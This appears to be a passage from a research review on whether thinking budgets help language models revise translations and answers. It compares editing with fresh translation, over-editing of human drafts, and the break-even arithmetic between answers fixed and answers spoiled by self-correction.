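With a budget of 1,000, editing and translating from scratch are nearly tied on GRB. On GRF, editing is ahead by 0.16 overall. It leads by 0.2 to 0.7 for every model except Qwen3-1.7B, which did about 0.8 points better from scratch. The draft may therefore help a little, at least when the judge has no human reference, but the gain is small considering that every text is translated twice.

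Thinking improves edits more than it improves direct translations, particularly on GRF, mainly because it prevents the damage some models did when they edited without it. Li and colleagues have good grounds for saying that a thinking budget makes self-correction more reliable, but that doesn't mean self-correction is the best use of that budget.

### The case for a plateau

The finding that thinking does not improve direct translation rests on COMET-22 and COMETKiwi as well as the Gemini scores. When the thinking budget rose from 0 to 1,000, the six models' average fell by 0.1 points out of 100 on COMET-22 and hardly changed on COMETKiwi. Editing was not evaluated with these two metrics.

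Li and colleagues also see a "reasoning ceiling" at around 600 tokens, where most of the models stopped thinking even when the budget allowed more. When they inserted "wait" to push the models past their usual stopping point, 55 of 64 scores fell across eight models, two budgets and four metrics. This is good evidence against forcing a model to continue, but it does not show whether the earlier thinking was useful.

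The two other models in the "wait" test, Cogito-3B and Cogito-8B, make the results look less consistent. With a budget of 1,000, direct translations by Cogito-3B lost 1.05 points on GRB and gained 0.92 on GRF, while those by Cogito-8B gained 0.26 on GRB and lost 0.40 on GRF. Neither model was included in the editing experiment, so the paper's comparison of direct translation with editing is partly a comparison of different groups of models.

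xAI's Grok-3-Mini, the only proprietary model in the study, offers just two levels of reasoning effort, low and high. Across eleven test sets, high effort changed its average by −0.064 on GRB and +0.033 on GRF. The effect varied with the material. On sentences with ambiguous words, high effort gained 0.45 GRB points, while on sentences with ambiguous grammar and no context to resolve it, high effort lost 0.78. Since Grok-3-Mini has no zero setting, the result says nothing about the step from no thinking to some. It is more like the step from 500 to 1,000 tokens in the editing experiment, which also added less than 0.1 points on average.

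The result was different for the three DRT models, which were trained for literary translation on examples with long reasoning. Li and colleagues tested them on new sentences from the same collection of similes and metaphors, using an additional Gemini score whose prompt described what 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 points mean. DRT-7B's score rose from 75.1 at a budget of 100 to 80.8 at 500, after which neither the score nor the amount of thinking changed much. This gain was far larger than any model's gain from editing. On GRB, however, the same model gained only 0.2 points over the same range, so the measured benefit of thinking can depend heavily on the scoring prompt. On whole literary documents, where the DRT models used most of whatever budget they had, their scores did not improve consistently.

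Independent tests of direct translation also suggest a plateau. Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, had the same six Qwen-3 models translate from English into ten languages, with either no thinking or up to 3,500 tokens. The results were mostly similar with and without thinking. On MetricX, an error score from 0 to 25, translations made without thinking were slightly better overall, usually by less than half a point. The smallest model showed a much larger difference in Czech, where thinking raised its error score from 13.6 to 22.9. Thinking may have had less room to improve these translations because the texts were general, whereas most of those in the editing study contain metaphors, cultural references or other known difficulties.

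Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) found in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* that thinking slightly improved direct translations by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B but slightly worsened the models' edits of human drafts.

These results support a plateau beyond the first several hundred tokens, but they do not show that it occurs only in direct translation.

### An experiment to separate the causes

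A controlled test would give each model every text under four conditions, with or without a draft and with or without a thinking budget. The instructions should be identical except for the mention of the draft. For each text, the effect of seeing a draft would be the difference in score between an edit and a fresh attempt at the same budget. Li and colleagues have already produced translations under all four conditions. If they kept those translations, they could answer much of the question without running the translation models again, by scoring them all with the same metrics and averaging the scores the same way.

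A fifth condition would start from a draft written with thinking. If a second pass improved that draft too, revision would have added something that a more careful first attempt had not. This condition would be closer to the fair test that Kamoi and colleagues describe, and easier to run on current commercial models whose thinking cannot be switched off.

The researchers would also need to record how many tokens the models used, because models with equal budgets may not do equal amounts of thinking. A model editing a draft might find nothing to change and stop after 100 tokens, but use 700 to translate from scratch. To compare the two at equal token use, the researchers would include the draft's tokens in the total for the edit. This would make little difference for a short sentence, where thinking uses most of the tokens, but much more for a long document.

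A fresh attempt with thinking can still include revision, since a model can draft and revise while it thinks. Zebaze and colleagues found signs that such drafts matter when they trained a small model to produce intermediate text before translating. This training beat ordinary training on finished translations when the intermediate text included draft translations, by up to 3.5 BLEU points for English to Xhosa, but not when it explained how to translate step by step. If Qwen-3 models draft in the same way while they think, comparing the four conditions would show whether a separate draft helps, but finding out how much the model had already revised would require examining its thinking text.

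## Do other translation studies find the same?

Other studies give mixed results. Marmonier and colleagues had two of the same Qwen-3 models edit human translations, and thinking made the edits slightly worse, although it improved the edits of two Gemma 4 models. The Qwen-3 result conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that thinking helps Qwen-3 models edit their own drafts. The most likely reason is that the human drafts were much better than these Qwen-3 models' own translations, but differences in prompts and scoring may also have contributed.

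### Editing human drafts

Marmonier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models, like human translators, move away from word-for-word versions as they revise. They used WMT24++, a set of 960 English passages from news, fiction, social media and speech transcripts. Each passage has a professional translation into each of 54 languages and regional varieties, along with the final text after a human editor checked that translation.

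In the editing task, the models received the English passage, the unedited human translation and the rest of the document in both languages, with instructions to post-edit the translation "if necessary". The Qwen-3 models and Google's Gemma 4 models did the task both with thinking on and with thinking off.

The scores come from MetricX-24, a Google model that estimates how serious a translation's errors are, from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). It compared each translation with the final human text. As a rough guide to the scale, *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) equates half a point with half a minor error.

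| Model | Own translation, thinking off | Own translation, thinking on | Edit of human draft, thinking off | Edit of human draft, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.266 | 8.140 | 3.284 | 3.508 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.645 | 6.254 | 3.255 | 3.378 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.984 | 4.736 | 3.138 | 3.047 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.581 | 3.320 | 2.898 | 2.762 |

The human drafts had an error score of 3.015, and both Qwen-3 models made them worse on average even without thinking. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's error score by 0.22 points, or about one extra minor error in every four or five passages, and Qwen3-32B's by 0.12. Thinking improved the edits of both Gemma models, and Gemma 4 31B was the only model whose edits were better than the drafts. The differences were statistically significant for both Qwen-3 models and Gemma 4 31B (p < 0.001).

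Two OLMo models, which edited only with thinking on, did the most damage, with error scores of 5.071 and 5.728.

Thinking improved all four models' direct translations, so whatever went wrong with Qwen-3's thinking was specific to editing these drafts.

### Drafts better than the model's own work

The quality of the draft could explain these results. The next table shows how far each model's own translation, written without thinking, fell short of the human draft, and how the model's edits turned out. Positive numbers mean more errors.

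| Model | Own translation minus human draft | Edit without thinking minus human draft | Edit with thinking minus edit without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5.25 | +0.27 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.63 | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +1.97 | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.57 | −0.12 | −0.14 |

The weaker a model was as a translator, the less thinking helped it edit, and thinking made the two weakest models worse at editing. A weak translator that thinks longer about a good translation has more chances to replace a correct phrase with a worse one. This gap in skill between translator and editor doesn't exist when a model edits its own draft, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. However, the pattern comes from only four models in two families, and could also reflect a difference in how Alibaba and Google train their models.

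Results for individual languages give the explanation some support. Thinking harmed Qwen3-8B's edits most in Kenyan Swahili (1.55 points), Zulu (1.41) and Tanzanian Swahili (1.16). When the model translated into these languages without a draft, its error scores were above 19 out of 25, so it can barely write them. These three languages account for about a third of its average loss.

Draft quality does not fully explain these results, though. In French, Qwen3-32B's own translations with thinking scored 3.292, against 3.660 for the human drafts (lower is better), yet thinking worsened the score of its edits from 2.727 to 2.865. In Chinese, where the model also translates about as well as the human drafts, thinking worsened the score from 2.000 to 2.120. The edits in both languages were still better than the drafts, so thinking only reduced the improvement.

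It is also unclear whether it matters that a person wrote the drafts. Researchers could test this by having Qwen3-8B edit translations by Gemma 4 31B, which are nearly as good as the human ones. If thinking hurt those edits too, the quality of the draft would matter more than its author. Marmonier and colleagues have released their translations, so others could run this test.

### Differences in thinking and scoring

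Marmonier and colleagues switched thinking on or off and allowed up to 16,000 tokens, far above the caps that Li and colleagues set. The difference may have been small in practice, since Qwen-3 models often stop well short of a cap. But the prompts in the newer study included whole documents, which gave the models more to consider. Testing several budgets on the same human drafts would show whether the harm grows with the amount of thinking.

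The prompt also changed with the thinking setting. It invited the model to reflect before answering when thinking was on, and told it not to write out any reasoning when thinking was off. Li and colleagues used the same prompt at every budget, which makes their comparison cleaner.

The scoring in the newer study favors leaving the draft alone. The reference for each passage is an edited version of the same human draft, and the human editors left roughly half of the drafts unchanged. In those cases, any rewording moves the text away from the reference, even if the new wording is just as good. If thinking led the Qwen-3 models to reword more, their scores would fall whether or not the translations got worse. This bias can't be the only cause, because Gemma 4 31B changed more than 90% of the drafts and still improved on them.

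The judge used by Li and colleagues may instead give higher scores for changes in style. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of literary translation, human raters found that revision improved fluency much more reliably than accuracy. The two scoring methods could therefore give the same edit conflicting scores.

The gains that Li and colleagues measured are also small for an LLM judge. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart a judge's scores for two translation systems must be for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. This threshold ranged from 0.37 to 6.1 points across twelve LLM judges and was above one point for ten of them. The Qwen-3 models gained about half a point on average from editing their own drafts, which is below most of these thresholds. The thresholds are only a rough guide, because Gemini-2.0-Flash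 was not among the twelve judges and a draft and its edit are more alike than two separate systems.

### Changing drafts that were already good

Marmonier and colleagues suggest that thinking leads Qwen-3 models to over-edit, or make unnecessary changes to a sound draft. All the models over-edited to some degree. Human editors changed 52.2% of drafts with an error score of 5 or less, while the models changed between 87% and 99%. The prompt included the words "if necessary", but they evidently had little effect.

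Qwen3-32B edited slightly more of these drafts with thinking, leaving 2.1% unchanged compared with 3.2% without it. This difference is too small to explain much of the loss, but it doesn't measure how much of each draft the model changed. A better test would measure the size of the edits and have bilingual readers judge which ones were needed.

The models were also slightly more likely to change a free translation than a literal one, whereas human editors were slightly more likely to change a literal one. A model would therefore be a little more likely than a human editor to leave the literal "She gave him a basket" alone and rewrite the free "She turned him down". The correlations are weak, at 0.03 for the human editors and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models, so they describe a tendency across thousands of passages and predict little about any single one.

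*Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (Bouthors, Crego and Yvon, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with GPT-4 that also had disappointing results. When Raunak and colleagues (2023) had the model list its edits before revising a translation, the revisions scored below the baseline.

Over-editing is a familiar problem in automatic post-editing. The correction task that Lavie and colleagues ran in 2025 for WMT, the annual machine translation conference, rewarded small changes. For example, if the source is *Non parliamo italiano* and the translation is "I don't speak Spanish!", an ideal system would change it to "We don't speak Italian". Three teams entered six systems, which corrected 6,000 translations in six language pairs. The systems could improve a translation's quality score, but often did so by moving further from the human translators' wording. The task compared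 complete systems, so it does not show what thinking contributed.

WMT (2026) introduced a task in which systems only have to decide whether a translation is free of errors. The organizers list automated post-editing among its uses. A reliable detector would let an editing system skip drafts that need no changes, and about half of the human drafts in WMT24++ needed none.

### Several versions in one reply

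Marmonier and colleagues also had models revise their own translations. They used a single prompt to request a translation, a brief assessment of what could be better, an improved version, and so on until there were between two and five versions. Thinking was always on, so the results do not show whether thinking helps revision. They do show how well a model improves a translation it wrote with thinking available, which the experiment by Li and colleagues could not show.

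| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.734 | 7.704 | 7.777 | 6.692 | 4.727 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.077 | 6.146 | 5.771 | 5.553 | 4.879 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.914 | 4.718 | 4.923 | 5.245 | 5.123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.502 | 3.353 | 3.487 | 3.762 | 4.101 |
| Versions scored, all models | 283,021 | 280,259 | 235,093 | 108,470 | 65,277 |

Qwen3-32B's average seems to improve steadily, from 6.077 to 4.879, while Gemma 4 31B's seems to get worse, from 3.502 to 4.101. But these averages do not cover the same texts. The Qwen-3 and Gemma models usually stopped after about three versions, and there are fewer than a quarter as many fifth versions as first versions. Even that count includes the two OLMo models, which often wrote more versions than the prompt allowed and probably produced most of the fourth and fifth ones. If Qwen3-32B wrote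 five versions mainly for easy passages or familiar languages, its average would fall even if revising did not improve its translations.

The comparison between the first two versions is safer because their totals are almost equal. The second version was 0.15 points better for Gemma 4 31B and 0.20 points better for Gemma 4 E4B. It was almost the same for Qwen3-8B and 0.07 points worse for Qwen3-32B.

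The Gemma models' gains are even smaller when measured against their direct translations, made when asked for only one version. With thinking on, Gemma 4 31B's direct translation scored 3.320, slightly better than its second version here. Gemma 4 E4B's direct translation and second version scored practically the same. The models may write a rougher first attempt when asked for several versions, then repair it in the second. The comparison is approximate, since about 9% of the prompts across all models have no scored first version.

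Although quality did not reliably improve, every model's translations became less literal from the first version to the second. Gemma 4 31B's fifth versions were less literal than the human translations, averaging 0.525 compared with 0.582 on an index where 1 is the most literal. Revision can therefore keep changing a text in the same way without making it more accurate.

A system can limit this risk by keeping the best revision rather than the last. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that revises its translation repeatedly and has language models compare the versions in pairs. It keeps the version with the most votes, so a poor late revision need not replace a good early one. In tests on the previous year's benchmark, pairwise voting clearly beat scoring each version separately.

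### What models write while they think about a translation

Models may not use their thinking budget to revise. Rajaee and colleagues examined the thinking of four models that translated from English into nine languages. The models typically divided the text into segments and translated them in order, without comparing alternatives or returning to earlier choices.

To measure this, Rajaee and colleagues counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of course in mathematical reasoning. Cohere's Command A Reasoning averaged 1.56 of these words per translation, compared with 0.107 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.006 for Claude Opus 4. The count is crude because a model can reconsider a phrase without using either word. It would also be too low for any model that returned a summary of its thinking instead of the full text.

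Thinking lowered all four models' average scores on XCOMET-XL, where higher is better. The losses were 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4, 1.0 for Command A Reasoning, 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1, whose scores fell most in Chinese, Korean and Japanese. The source texts came from WMT24++, the dataset on which Marmonier and colleagues found that thinking improved direct translation by Qwen-3 and Gemma 4. The two studies used different models and metrics, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

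Better thinking text did not reliably improve translations either. Rajaee and colleagues gave two models the thinking that Claude Opus 4 had written for the same passage. DeepSeek-R1's translations improved, but Command A Reasoning's did not.

Mistakes in thinking can also carry over to the translation. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B translates "a chick's down" into Spanish. In its thinking, the model uses *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón* (soft feathers), and the wrong word appears in the answer.

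Bao and Carpuat used GPT-5.2 to look for such errors in translations from English into seven languages, with 100 sentences per language. They ignored mistakes that a model corrected later in its thinking. GPT-5.2 flagged at least one uncorrected error in 72.8% of the thinking texts by Qwen3-8B and 80.1% of those by Mistral's Ministral-3-8B.

Some of those reports were wrong. Bilingual annotators checked samples of Qwen3-8B's work and confirmed 93.1% of the reported errors for Urdu but only 50.0% for Spanish. This difference is consistent with the quality of the translations, since a majority of annotators found a serious error in 28 of 30 Urdu translations but considered 24 of 30 Spanish ones correct.

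Bao and Carpuat then tested whether correcting the thinking would correct the translation. They deleted the faulty sentence, or added a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and had the model translate again from the altered thinking. These changes resolved fewer than 7% of the errors for Qwen3-8B and between 41% and 60% for Ministral-3-8B. Qwen3-8B's translations evidently depend little on any one sentence of its thinking, at least when it receives that thinking as part of the prompt.

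A more drastic method was to delete the error and have the model rewrite its thinking from that point. This resolved 50% to 63% of Qwen3-8B's errors, but the translations' COMET scores fell, probably because the new thinking introduced other mistakes. The most successful method was to show the model a correct human translation while it wrote its thinking. This resolved 72% to 84% of the errors, but a model translating a new text would not have such a translation.

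These experiments involve direct translation, so they cannot show how a model thinks about a finished draft. They do suggest that a model can identify an error without removing it. Bouthors and colleagues found that a specially trained Qwen3-8B generally translated worse when it wrote a draft in its thinking before the final version, whereas Zebaze and colleagues found drafts useful in training a different model.

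Many translations may leave little to fix. To create training examples, Rajaee and colleagues asked a specialized translation model to write a deliberately rough draft, revise it for accuracy and then for fluency, and produce a final version. They kept about 320,000 documents and scored every stage with MetricX. Fewer than 10% improved by more than half a point. The researchers attribute this to the model's strength, since it often translated well in a single pass even when asked for a rough draft.

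## Why can a second look make a right answer wrong?

A language model often fails to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so when it revises, it changes some right answers too. If most first answers are right, making a small share of them wrong can cancel the gain from correcting a large share of the wrong ones.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it flips. After one round of revision:

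```
accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f
```

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stayed right, and the second is the share that revision fixed. Revision therefore helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, that is, if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ah*.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right (*a* = 0.90) and revision makes 2% of those answers wrong (*h* = 0.02). That loses 18 right answers, so revision must fix more than 18 of the 100 wrong ones (*f* > 0.18) to improve accuracy. The fix rate must therefore be more than nine times the flip rate. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that this multiple rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a flip rate above about 5.3% lowers accuracy even if revision fixes every wrong answer.

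Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested how 29 open models revised their own answers on three benchmarks. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has school-level word problems, and Corr2Cause has questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table shows six cases for which the paper gives full counts.

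| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Flip rate | Fix rate | Fix rate needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 6.7% | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 16.3% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 8.6% | +1.7 |
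| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 45.6% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 31.3% | −0.3 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but it still gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to lose. Prompts and settings differed between models, so the rates depend on the procedure as well as the model.

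A model's second answer can differ from its first by chance, so correcting a wrong answer does not prove that the model found the error. Chance alone would produce about as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus made 31 right answers wrong and 27 wrong answers right.

A low flip rate doesn't by itself show that a model revises well. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B had to choose whether to keep or change each answer, and it kept them all, including 533 right answers and 786 wrong ones.

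### Revising again and again

If *f* and *h* stay constant, each round turns accuracy *a* into *f* + (1 − *f* − *h*)*a*. Accuracy stops changing when the two are equal, which gives the limit *L*:

```
L   = f / (f + h)
a_t = L − (1 − f − h)^t × (L − a_0)
```

Here *a_0* is the first accuracy and *a_t* is the accuracy after *t* rounds. Revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below its limit. With *h* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.18, the limit is 90%, so a model that starts at 90% stays there. With *f* = 0.30, the limit is 93.75%, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2% after one round and 92.0% after two. With *f* = 0.10, the limit is 83.3%, and accuracy falls from 90% toward it.

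Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They call 1 − *h* the confidence level and *f* the critique score. To test the theory, they estimated both rates from a single round and predicted accuracy over five rounds, using eight models and eight benchmarks, though not in every combination. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones, and accuracy approached the limit without passing it. When they artificially set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, its final accuracy was always about the same. With the revision prompt "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell toward a limit below its starting point.

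These tests support the formula for revision in which each prompt repeats the question and includes only the latest answer, which helps keep the rates constant. In a loop like Self-Refine, where the model receives all its earlier drafts, the rates could change from round to round. They could also change if revision fixes the easy errors first, because the remaining errors would be harder to fix and *f* would fall.

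Yang and colleagues go too far when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limit on accuracy depends on the measured rates. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B kept the rates in the table above, repeated revision would raise its accuracy on GSM8K from 79.5% to about 92%.

### The 2023 evidence of harm

The best-known evidence against self-correction comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested four models in 2023. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from three tests: GSM8K; CommonSenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while the other models answered samples of 200. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions.

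The last column of the table shows a version in which the correct answers decided when to stop revising.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
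| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Without the correct answers, accuracy was lower after two rounds in every row. The worst case was GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where the first round must have made about half of the right answers wrong, or more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this benchmark often seem somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it toward one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to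 correct a wrong one.

The smaller losses are less certain. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich points out that it had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it fixed between 0 and 9 answers and turned between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. A split as uneven as 8 to 0 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but one as uneven as 17 to 9 would arise about 17% of the time. The published totals do not show which case is closer to what happened.

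### Answer keys and weak first prompts

Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had found gains. Their first criticism was that two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, checked each answer against the answer key and revised only the wrong ones. That sets *h* to zero, so accuracy becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* and cannot fall.

Under this rule, even random guessing looks like self-correction. On CommonSenseQA, a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would find the right one within two rounds half of the time. GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of the questions correctly at first, so guessing would have raised its accuracy to 87.9%. Self-correction raised it to 89.7%, only 1.8 points higher.

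Kamoi and colleagues classify experiments that rely on an answer key as unrealistic because, unlike the result of a code test, an answer key isn't available to someone with a new question.

The second criticism was that some first prompts were weaker than the revision prompts, as in the Self-Refine task where only the feedback step checked for missing concepts. Kamoi and colleagues also found that some Self-Refine prompts for the first answer contained worked examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts had suitable ones. They found that in several studies of toxic language, only the revision prompts included a request for harmless text. A weak first prompt lowers *a* and produces errors that are easy to fix, which raises *f*. Both changes make revision look better than it would be for a user who started with a good prompt.

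### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues replied that the prompts Huang's group used had caused much of the harm. An instruction to find problems with an answer implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When asked to find problems with that answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally whether the response gave the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

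They also recommended a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the one with the highest score. Above zero, a random choice between "yes" and "no" could lead the model to reject an answer it would normally accept.

The table gives their average accuracy at zero temperature, over six benchmarks for most models.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" prompt | "Correct or incorrect" prompt | Neutral prompt |
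|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84% | 69.07% | 73.50% | 75.93% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.09% | 80.52% | 86.66% | 89.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.15% | 55.97% | 55.75% | 56.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.79% | 62.10% | 71.78% | 74.76% |

Neutral wording prevents most of the damage from a second look but adds little. For three of the four models, the neutral prompt scored 7 to 13 points higher than the one that asked for problems, but only 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than the first answer. On CommonSenseQA, the gain for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B was a single question out of 1,221.

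A second experiment appears to show much larger gains, with Qwen2.5-14B rising from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the low starting score may reflect a problem with the first prompt or with how the software read the answers. The 3-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 85.2% on its first attempt, and a model nearly five times larger should not start 11 points lower.

Zero temperature alone does not stop revision from lowering accuracy. Huang and colleagues had already used it for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, with a prompt that told the model to assume its answer could be either correct or incorrect, and accuracy still fell. Liu and colleagues consider even that wording a hint that the model should change its answer. In their own tests, a higher temperature harmed GPT-3.5's revisions but barely affected GPT-4-Turbo's.

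More recent results also suggest that neutral wording reduces the harm but doesn't guarantee a gain. Zhang gave 11 models five revision instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. The neutral instruction did the least damage, but all five lowered average accuracy.

### Answers that are easy to check

Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no major study had shown successful self-correction through prompting alone in general tasks. They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. They also said that studies that report failed self-correction should use strong revision prompts.

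Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task, SAT, is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The models revised their SAT answers directly but wrote a critique before revising on BBEH and HLE. The paper reports fixes and flips as shares of all questions, which the table converts into the rates used here. The BBEH and HLE rows cover multiple-choice questions.

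| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Flip rate | Fix rate | Fix rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 37.9% | 19.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 77.3% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68.1% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0% | 8.3% | 11.5% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 63.0% | 17.3% | 9.8% |
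| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 14.2% |

On SAT, revision fixed most wrong answers and made almost no right ones wrong, as the exception predicts. On HLE, it made most of Claude Haiku 4.5's and DeepSeek V3.1's right answers wrong. Their accuracy still rose, but only because they had so few right answers to lose. This harm is easy to overlook when it is measured as a share of all questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from right to wrong on 8.5% of HLE questions, which was more than three-quarters of those it had first answered correctly.

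Some results go beyond the exceptions that Kamoi and colleagues allowed in their survey. Stav and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on BBEH questions without answer options rose from 35.3% to 47.0% when it critiqued its first answer and then answered again. The survey mainly covers papers up to May 2024, so it does not rule out such gains in newer models. But writing the critique also gave the model more room to reason, and Stav and colleagues did not compare the revisions with fresh attempts of equal length. The gain could therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from having a draft.

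### How thinking could change the two rates

A thinking budget could raise *f* by letting the model check its draft and work out a replacement. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in their own output that they would correct in text from elsewhere. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by an average of 89.3%. Reasoning models often produce such words themselves, so thinking may trigger corrections they would not otherwise attempt. But these tests start from wrong answers, so they don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one.

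Thinking could also lower *h*, because the model can examine the evidence before it decides whether to change the answer. Liu and colleagues tested the order of reasons and verdict with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, starting from first answers written without reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy from 75.35% to 74.77% when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and raised it to 75.92% when the reasons came first. Each change amounts to only about seven questions. Asking for reasoning in the first call also produced 75.92%, so revision did no better than reasoning from the start.

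More thinking might instead raise the flip rate *h*, since it gives the model more chances to change a correct answer. If first-answer accuracy is 90%, a larger budget that raised the fix rate from 15% to 25% would add one percentage point. If it also raised the flip rate from 2% to 3%, the loss of 0.9 points would almost cancel that gain.

Thinking before the first answer can raise *a*, which increases the fix rate needed for revision to improve accuracy. It may also leave only errors that are hard to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. In Zhang's results, however, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had both a much higher first accuracy and a higher fix rate than Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark.

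### Measurements at different budgets

No published study appears to have given a reasoning model the same drafts to revise under different thinking budgets and counted both the wrong answers it corrected and the right answers it made wrong. The closest work measures how answers change when a model thinks longer within a single call.

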